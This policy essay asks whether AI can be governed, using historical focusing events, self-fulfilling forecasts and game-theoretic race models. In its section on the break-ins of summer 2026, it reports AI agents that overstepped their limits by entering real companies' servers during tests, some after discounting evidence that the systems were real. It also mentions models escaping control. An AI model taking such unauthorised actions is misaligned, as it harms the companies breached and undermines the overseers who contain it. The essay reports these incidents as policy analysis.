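Neither the disclosure rules nor the lack of a cap on capability should change anyone's view much, because both sides expected the rules and few optimists expected a cap by 2026. A better test of governability will come if the European Commission ever uses its power to recall a model over a leading developer's objections.

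Some results fit neither reading. The encryption companies fought controls to the end, but TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that several AI chief executives were asking for a slowdown by September 2026, although the same companies were still racing one another. The strictest American restriction on a model came from an administration that had spent months trying to override state safety laws. The votes on data centers may slow the growth of computing power more than any safety law has. Optimists were right that data centers are visible and hard to move, but they expected national governments to exploit this for security. Local voters did so instead, probably with their electricity bills in mind.

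### Unwilling or unable

Countries may have no treaty limiting AI because they don't want one or because they couldn't verify one. The record since 2023 is much better evidence of what governments want than of what they could verify. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident needs no new technology, so laws requiring these steps show only that legislators were willing to pass them. The failed pause of 2023 also reflects a lack of will.

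Political will can also change fast. The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but by December no major proposal would have overridden a stronger state law. Forecasts based on politicians' reluctance can go out of date within months. However, a treaty needs political will on both sides, and China has dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar.

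*Pacing the Frontier* provides the best evidence of a technical obstacle. It states that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist. Its signers know the technology well, but they also work for companies that benefit if the lack of tools postpones a slowdown. That is a reason to test the claim rather than dismiss it. The tools may be impossible to build, or governments may not have funded them.

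The American-Chinese talks don't show whether the barrier to an agreement is technical or political. Unlike the test-ban negotiators of 1963, the two governments have not publicly proposed any limit that inspectors could check. If they agreed on one and then abandoned it because inspectors couldn't measure a training run without stealing secrets, that would be strong evidence of a technical barrier. If they refused a limit even though working inspection tools existed, the barrier would be political.

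Congress has begun to consider funding some of the missing measurements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office describes as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help. Regulators would need that information to enforce a limit on automated research, but the bill wouldn't impose such a limit.

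## Whether disasters make a technology governable

If the main barrier to governing AI is political, a disaster could remove it. Many people expect a "warning shot", a limited AI catastrophe that frightens governments into cooperating. On this view, any verdict on AI's governability holds only until such a catastrophe happens.

But a shock mostly changes what people want, not the technology. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages. Congress passed a sweeping surveillance law within seven weeks, but Gregg dropped his idea, and the 1990s limits on exporting encryption didn't return. Strong encryption was already in ordinary software around the world, and the attacks didn't make it easier to withdraw.

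### How a disaster becomes a law

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a public problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The public and officials learn of the harm at about the same time, so groups that benefit from existing policy have little time to shape the story. Campaigners for change gain members and a vivid example of the problem.

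The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea to John Kingdon's theory of how governments take up issues. Kingdon thought that people notice a problem, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood or the people in office change, all more or less separately. A major law becomes possible when all three come together in a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. A disaster raises attention and briefly weakens opponents, but somebody must already have a proposal.

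The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped break a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Pictures of oil-soaked birds made opposition embarrassing, and in 1990 Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls for tankers. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its harm was hard to see and the two sides of the nuclear power debate had already taken firm positions.

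Birkland found that earthquakes tend to start debates about preventing damage, while hurricanes tend to start debates about relief money. He credited the difference largely to a more cohesive community of earthquake specialists, who had something to propose after an earthquake.

### Shocks that led to control

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the partial test ban. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested a direct line before the crisis, and two months before it the Americans and British had proposed a treaty allowing only underground tests. Public fear of radioactive fallout might have produced the treaty anyway, but the crisis probably helped.

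Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because a US regulator, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years on hearings and a bill aimed largely at high drug prices, and opponents had stripped down the bill by the time newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a stronger version that autumn without a dissenting vote.

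The new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But thalidomide's problem was safety, and regulators could already reject a drug as unsafe, as Kelsey's refusal showed. Legislators had used the disaster to pass a measure written for another purpose.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules, which they published in 1978. Another committee of exporters had already drafted a list of goods that should require safeguards. The London group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then went more than a decade without a full meeting, until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program revived it in 1991.

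After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted the accident only when Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted one convention requiring prompt notice of accidents and another on emergency help, drawing on guidelines the IAEA had recently published. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making* (Deegan, 2003) describes a similar bias in disaster policy, which often favors response and relief over prevention.

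### Shocks that led to a race, or to nothing

In January 1957, the United States proposed international inspection of space launches. That October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch harmed nobody, so it isn't a focusing event in the strict sense, but it alarmed Americans as much as many disasters have. Afterward, Congress created NASA and funded more science education, and politicians demanded more missiles.

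In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. The leak was strong evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty on biological weapons, yet the treaty still has no inspectors.

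Hiroshima was a far larger shock, yet the Baruch Plan failed, as did most of the other radical proposals that Hatz dates to 1944–1951.

| Shock | Proposal ready? | Cause soon clear? | Who had to agree | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Two rivals | Faster competition |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Yes | Yes | One legislature | Stricter drug approval |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Two or three governments | Hotline, partial test ban |
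| India's test, 1974 | Partly | Yes | Seven exporters | Common export rules |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | No | Many governments | No new controls |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Many governments | Notice and assistance |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Yes | Yes | One legislature | Double-hulled tankers |
| September 11, 2001 | Yes | Yes | One legislature | Surveillance law, no encryption limits |

These are hand-picked famous cases, so they can't show how often shocks lead to control, but they can rule out some explanations. Visible victims helped with thalidomide and the oil spill but weren't necessary for control, since India's test killed nobody. The number of parties seems to matter mainly when a rule is demanding. Single legislatures imposed the costliest rules on industry, while the many countries that negotiated after Chernobyl agreed to little more than warning and helping one another.

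In all five cases where a shock led to control of a technology, at least a partial proposal already existed. Dion's method for testing necessary conditions gives a 97% probability that a ready proposal is necessary, if the alternative is that only half of successes have one. But somebody has usually drafted a proposal, and if 90% of successes would have one even if it weren't necessary, the probability is only 63%. Sputnik and September 11 also show that having a proposal isn't enough.

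Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis involved the same two rivals but led them to different conclusions. After Sputnik in 1957, Americans concluded that the danger was being behind. During the Cuban crisis in 1962, both governments saw that they might blunder into a war neither wanted. But Soviet leaders had backed down from a position of weakness, so they also saw danger in being behind and went on to expand their missile forces.

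### Why a warning shot might speed up a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a warning shot by itself changes little, because the disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the winner gets a prize *W* and the loser gets nothing, and an unsafe system costs everyone *D*. If a company thinks its own system would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *q*, the advantage of winning over losing is

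*pW* + (*p* − *q*)*D*

If the company thinks both systems are equally safe, *D* disappears from the formula, so learning that disasters are worse than expected doesn't affect its choice. If it thinks its own system is safer, a larger *D* gives it more reason to win. With *W* at 100, *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.90, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 increases the advantage of winning from 100 to 145.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that companies must race. If they could all stop, a larger *D* would make stopping more attractive. Even in the model, a shock can help if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

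### The break-ins of summer 2026

AI had something like a series of focusing events in 2026. In July, two OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident prompted calls for regulation and for safer ways of testing frontier models, according to *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had entered three companies' systems, according to *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. The models had been attempting hacking exercises meant to be simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were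 real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

These cases had an identifiable cause, but no injured people to photograph and no clear legal responsibility. Prosecutors have long experience with human hackers, but ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) describes responsibility for an AI agent's break-in as unsettled.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed that extinction was possible. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress who then called for urgent action. Their ideas included a kill switch, a select committee and a ban on superintelligence. A senior Democrat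 on one House committee disagreed with Coxon, saying "I think he's wrong."

Three senators, two of them Republicans, were soon negotiating a safety bill. Sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

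Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist called for mandatory national safety requirements, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". When Solender wrote, the House had only four working days left before the elections. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills.

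Kingdon's theory explains this fairly well. Attention was high, and some proposals existed, including the FRONTIER Act from July. But the opponents had political power. Republicans controlled both houses, their House leaders showed little urgency, and President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Which rules changed

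No new federal law followed the break-ins or the resignation. Governments and companies did respond in other ways:

- **California** adopted two laws on September 9. One requires the state to designate independent organizations to assess frontier models, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators had passed both before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have produced them, though the July break-ins may have helped.
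- **The White House** relied on September's voluntary accord and October's demand for incident reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before.
- **Federal agencies** published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic under existing consumer protection law, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
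- **OpenAI** paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, three days later.

OpenAI's pause was the largest immediate change in a developer's behavior. It followed reports that the company's agents had reached government websites, and no law required it. This is some evidence against the racing model, although a temporary pause doesn't show that a company would give up its lead.

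A different shock produced a binding rule much faster. On October 29 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected that a former executive at a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. The customer already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced chips 18 days after the *Times* report, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The department already had the legal power to act without Congress. The scandal also involved a rival gaining access to American technology, which both parties already wanted to prevent.

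### A strike with a disputed cause

The deadliest event of 2026 that people have linked to AI seems to have changed the fewest rules. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

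The Minab strike does not appear to have led to any published rule on military AI, and it is unclear whether it influenced the unwritten understanding on the subject that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November. Anyone who thinks the software was a minor factor can call for better intelligence instead of AI rules, and the government that carried out the attack also holds the evidence. In both respects, the case resembles Sverdlovsk more than thalidomide.

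### Why waiting for a disaster is a poor plan

Minab suggests that AI disasters may often be ambiguous. Software usually acts alongside people who can share the blame, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what a model did. The response to a disaster could also come too late. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, while open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within about four to seven months. By the time a law restricted the model responsible, people might be able to download an equivalent. A bad enough first disaster might leave nobody able to respond.

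Rules passed after a disaster may also be bad. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would have let courts block a model only when a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model, and to threaten either $1 billion in losses or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The draft would have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. Critics said it could make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to reconsider the thresholds. Legislators in a hurry may accept whatever text is available, and the companies they want to regulate have the money to prepare one in advance.

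Waiting for a catastrophe before regulating also sets a very high standard of proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that demands for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. The paper argues that regulation should first aim to make risks easier to identify and study. Mandatory incident reports and preserved records would help with this, and would also make it easier to establish the cause of a later disaster.

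A forecaster can account for possible disasters without counting on them to produce effective laws. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious AI disaster in the next five years, and that the chance of an effective law is 35% if one happens and 10% if not. The overall chance of an effective law is then 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that failure can remain the more probable outcome even when a disaster is fairly likely and would more than triple the chance of an effective law. If having a good draft law ready raised the chance after a disaster from 35% to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 30%.

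Drafting legislation takes little effort compared with almost anything else governments could do about AI, and a draft may be useful even if no disaster comes. The experience of 2026 suggests that it should establish who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, and give an independent body the power to seize records and investigate. It should also let companies coordinate a pause without antitrust liability. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their slowdown broke antitrust law. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider rules they had passed in a panic.

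Drafters also need more than one version of a bill, since nobody knows whether the disaster will involve a cyberattack, a pathogen or a weapon. A bill to license hosted models would do little after an attack that used an open-weight model. Supporters could publish each version now and state the kind of incident it is meant to prevent, so that legislators can check whether it fits the disaster they face.

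## How predictions of failure can bring failure about

Few people will draft a bill or fund an inspection tool for an agreement they consider hopeless. A confident forecast that nobody can govern AI might therefore help make itself true. The American sociologist Merton (1948) named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He described a fictional bank with sound finances that was ruined when a rumor that it was failing led depositors to withdraw their money.

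Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each arms in response to the other's precautions, and the growing stockpiles help bring the war on. Merton called the opposite case, a forecast that fails because people act on it, a suicidal prophecy, though most people now call it self-defeating. For example, a warning of heavy traffic may keep enough drivers at home to leave the roads clear.

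Some predictions can't affect what they predict. As Merton pointed out, forecasts of Halley's comet don't change its orbit. Parts of the pessimistic reading are similar, since a file of model weights is equally easy to copy whatever anyone believes. Other parts do depend on belief, because a government that expects its rival to cheat may race, and one that thinks verification is impossible won't pay engineers to attempt it. If talks then fail, pessimists can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

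### Two games with different answers

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race toward more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 4*p* from holding back. From racing it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better if

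4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3

A country that is 70% sure its rival will hold back will therefore hold back too, and one that is only 60% sure will race. If a gloomy forecast lowers both countries' confidence from 70% to 60%, they end up in a race that neither wanted, even though the technology has not changed.

This game is a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, because in each neither side gains by changing course alone. If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at any probability *p*.

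| Belief that the rival will hold back | Expected payoff from holding back | From racing, if racing alone pays 3 | From racing, if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

If countries face a prisoner's dilemma, a forecast of failure does no harm, because they would have raced anyway. Anyone who accuses pessimists of causing the failure they predict therefore assumes a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers shared restraint to getting ahead while its rival holds back.

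### Which game describes AI

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is a trust dilemma. States would race for it only if it promised a decisive military advantage. But a rival might start a war to prevent such an advantage, the system might escape control, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine, so states could reasonably hold back even if their means of verifying the rival's restraint were far from perfect.

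That low threshold comes from the assumption that shared restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone. A government confident that it could control a superintelligence would choose very different numbers. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would hold back if it put the Chinese risk at 5%, so here too the decision depends on what a government believes about its rival.

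*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The simple game leaves out this effect because both countries choose at the same moment. In reality, each can watch what the other builds, and a new data center may do more than any forecast to persuade a rival to race.

Two models from 2026 suggest that both games are possible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare states that differ in ability and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how much the states fear losing control, the model has four kinds of stable result:

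- both states pause
- both race
- the leader pauses while the laggard races
- either a shared pause or a shared race can last, and trust decides which

A forecast about the rival can change the result only in the last case. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which is discouraging if a lag of a few months between Chinese and American models means the two countries are close. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but not all of the model's results support their cause.

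In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing is the only stable outcome if a disaster is unlikely, and a slower pace is the only one if it is very likely. In between, both are stable, so the outcome can depend on what each company expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

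In both models, fear of disaster can change which game the players are in. Suppose that racing alone yields 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a race by either side reduces both sides' payoffs by 2 in expected harm. Racing alone now yields 3, a mutual race 0 and holding back alone −2. Restraint becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds two-thirds, so the game is now a trust dilemma. A warning about AI's dangers can therefore have an effect even where reassurance about the rival would have had none. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier result because it assumes that a catastrophe would harm every player equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first.

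AI companies' public statements are poor evidence of whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Leaders in a trust dilemma would say this sincerely. But in a prisoner's dilemma each company also gains if the others slow down, so its leader has reason to call for a slowdown even if the company would keep racing. A binding promise to stop if the others did would be more informative, because a company that expected to profit from racing alone would refuse to sign.

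### The German bomb and the missile gap

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) reports that Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans didn't know this, and the article accepts that their scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew in 1942.

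By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that the German bomb program had stalled. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the American project, but almost none of his colleagues did. The United States finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered and used it on Japan. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the project, but the work continued after that reason was gone. This suggests that correcting a mistaken belief may not stop a race, at least once a government has spent heavily and found other uses for the weapon.

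The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany never built one, but Soviet spies stole secrets from the American project, which sped up the Soviet bomb. The mistaken belief about Germany thus helped to create a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

In the late 1950s many American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that it had four, while the United States had about forty. The US Army and Navy had doubted the "missile gap", but their dissent had little influence, and the true figures stayed secret for years.

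The Soviets had fewer missiles than the United States when Americans feared a missile gap, and the American buildup put them further behind. The claim that they were ahead therefore did not fulfill itself, though people often cite it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A broader belief, that the two countries were in an all-out missile race, may have done so. The buildup gave Moscow a reason to expand its own forces, though it had others, including its retreat over Cuba. The episode is better evidence that secrecy and poor intelligence can sustain a false belief than that the belief caused the whole arms race.

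The Bulletin article uses these two cases because the fears were mistaken, and it acknowledges that some crash programs are justified. For instance, the Soviet Union really was working on a hydrogen bomb when President Truman ordered the American program to proceed in 1950.

### Whether Kennedy's warning defeated itself

Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear powers looks like a self-defeating prophecy, since only about seven countries had the bomb by the end of the 1970s and only ten have ever had it. Vermeer finds that worries about such spread led to several attempts to prevent it. The partial test ban came less than five months after the forecast, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature five years later.

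The timing fits, but fear of nuclear proliferation predated Kennedy's forecast. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and other officials were making similar predictions. Many countries also had their own reasons not to acquire the bomb, such as its cost or an ally's protection, and the forecast may simply have been too high. Kennedy's words probably strengthened an existing campaign, but nobody can say how many countries they kept from getting the bomb.

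Kennedy was arguing for a test ban in March 1963 when he warned that nuclear weapons would spread unless such efforts succeeded. His listeners could therefore do something to prevent it. A forecast that the weapons would spread whatever anyone did would have given them a reason to prepare for a world of 25 nuclear powers, perhaps by acquiring nuclear weapons themselves.

### How people respond to what seems settled

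Psychologists have tested whether people come to favor an outcome because they expect it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate higher when the forecast favored him, even if he belonged to the other party. The rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush was only marginally significant, and people with no party preference showed no clear effect.

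A forecast of victory also shows that a candidate is popular, and that popularity alone might have swayed people. In the second experiment, which avoided this problem, researchers told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a large change as more desirable, or at least less undesirable, when they were told it was more likely, whether fees were going up or down. The stated odds of a small change did not affect their ratings.

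The psychologist Kristin Laurin looked for the same effect in real events in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers. Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 others the following week, and the second group liked the ban more. In Ontario, she surveyed 127 smokers shortly before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 shortly after it. The later group played down how much they had ever smoked there. Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. Afterward, nearly twice as many had become more favorable to him as had become less favorable.

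The inauguration study is much stronger evidence than the water-bottle samples, which are tiny and consist of different people. The size of the effect also varies. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that opinion shifted more after the Supreme Court legalized abortion than after it legalized same-sex marriage.

How people respond to a restriction seems to depend a great deal on how certain it is. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), 76 students read about lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the limits would definitely take effect, and others that they would take effect if officials approved them, which was likely. Compared with students who read nothing about a new law, the first group was more favorable to lower limits and the second group was less favorable. Both effects came from the students who drove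 often. An experiment with 258 Americans on a ban on using phones while driving had similar results. People placed less importance on the freedom to use their phones when they were certain to lose it, and more when the ban had even a small chance of failing.

If this applies to AI, telling the public that "nothing can stop it" should make them more accepting, while telling them that "it will probably go ahead" should provoke resistance. None of these experiments concerned AI, however, and the American votes against data centers show that years of confident talk about AI's progress haven't produced general acceptance. The construction of a data center was not settled, though, because residents could still block it. The findings also offer legislators some encouragement. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes Laurin's conclusion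 that polls taken before a new policy starts will overestimate opposition to it afterward.

These experiments measure what people like, not what they expect a rival to do. They can help explain why voters might stop demanding AI rules, but they offer little evidence about whether the US government trusts the Chinese government.

### Claims that the race can't be stopped

Officials, companies and critics of regulation have all described an AI race as a fact. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called it "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons reports. That October, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel and colleagues.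 It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence. In February 2026, Anthropic used a similar argument about its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

These arguments are weaker than they seem. A country that stops alone does badly in both games, so that danger doesn't help predict whether an agreement to stop together would last. Alibaba's spending is weak evidence too, because a Chinese company that could see American companies racing would invest heavily in either game. The critics would need to show that China would keep racing even if it could confirm that the United States had stopped.

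*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. It warns that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and it looks for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead. AI may be especially prone to false alarms because progress is easy to fake. The Bulletin article cites AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a country could pretend to have an advanced system and lead its rivals to pursue something nobody can build.

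Nobody has measured how much race rhetoric speeds up AI development. In the earlier survey experiment on relations with China, most messages about competition barely changed Americans' views. Officials might respond more strongly, but they also see intelligence reports and budgets, which should make them rely less on slogans. The rhetoric probably does more to justify a race that companies and governments already want than to start one.

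### Misplaced hope and accurate gloom

Unfounded optimism can be just as harmful. Vermeer notes that after 1945 some American policymakers believed the United States could keep its nuclear monopoly indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 proved them wrong, and anyone who had relied on the monopoly had lost four years they could have used to prepare.

In the trust dilemma, a country can do worse by overestimating the chance that its rival will show restraint. A country that puts that chance at 70% will hold back. If the true chance is 50%, holding back has an average payoff of 2.0, compared with 2.5 for racing, and half the time it brings nothing. Analysts who exaggerate the chances of a treaty to encourage one could therefore lead a government to hold back when racing would have served it better, and few governments would believe them again.

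Pessimists can also reply that a forecast may influence events and still be correct. Suppose an AI treaty has a 10% chance of success if governments expect failure and don't prepare, and a 40% chance if they think success is reasonably likely and do prepare. A forecaster who announces either figure will be right if governments believe her, so a record of accurate predictions can't show which figure she should have announced. She should publish both, with their conditions, so that readers can see how much preparation would improve the odds. In a prisoner's dilemma the two figures would be nearly the same, and the pessimist would not be to blame for a failure.

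Merton's own test was to see what happened when people stopped acting on the belief. White trade unionists in the United States had excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. In industries where unions admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Merton doubted that education alone could break such a circle, and in this case admitting Black workers to the unions broke it.

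A comparable test for AI would give each government good evidence about the other's behavior, for instance through declared training runs that both could check. If both then slowed down, that would show that mistrust had been driving much of the race. If either kept racing after confirming that its rival had slowed, the pessimists would have been right about which game the governments were playing.

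## Choosing between restricting AI and defending against it

Governments might one day learn from declared training runs how much mistrust drives the AI race, but they have to choose a policy before then. One option is a restriction regime, which limits who may build, hold or use a technology. The other is a defensive strategy, which prepares society to withstand misuse of the technology on the assumption that it will spread. People who doubt that governments can control AI tend to prefer defense, but the right choice also depends on each policy's drawbacks and how badly it could fail.

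### What the main proposals recommend

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States deter rival states through threats of sabotage, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To stop terrorists, it would instead keep dangerous models away from them indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models.

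In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner accepts that terrorists may use AI for catastrophic attacks but thinks nonproliferation would fail as a lasting policy. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier, which always takes enormous resources to reach, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which takes fewer resources to achieve each year. To illustrate the second kind, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

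Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, governments would know what attackers will soon be able to do and could prepare. She supports delaying the spread of a capability to lengthen this buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares defense to climate adaptation, which reduces the damage from warming without cutting emissions. The paper describes three points at which society can intervene after a capability has spread. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails, for example, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train employees to recognize the emails, or plant false documents so that a successful thief learns less. The paper presents these measures as a complement to restricting AI.

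The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they still reject nonproliferation, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they call the American chip controls a modest intervention.

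Vaynman and Volpe advise limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. This approach suits governments, which can retaliate when a rival breaks its word, but it is much less useful against a terrorist group that has made no promises.

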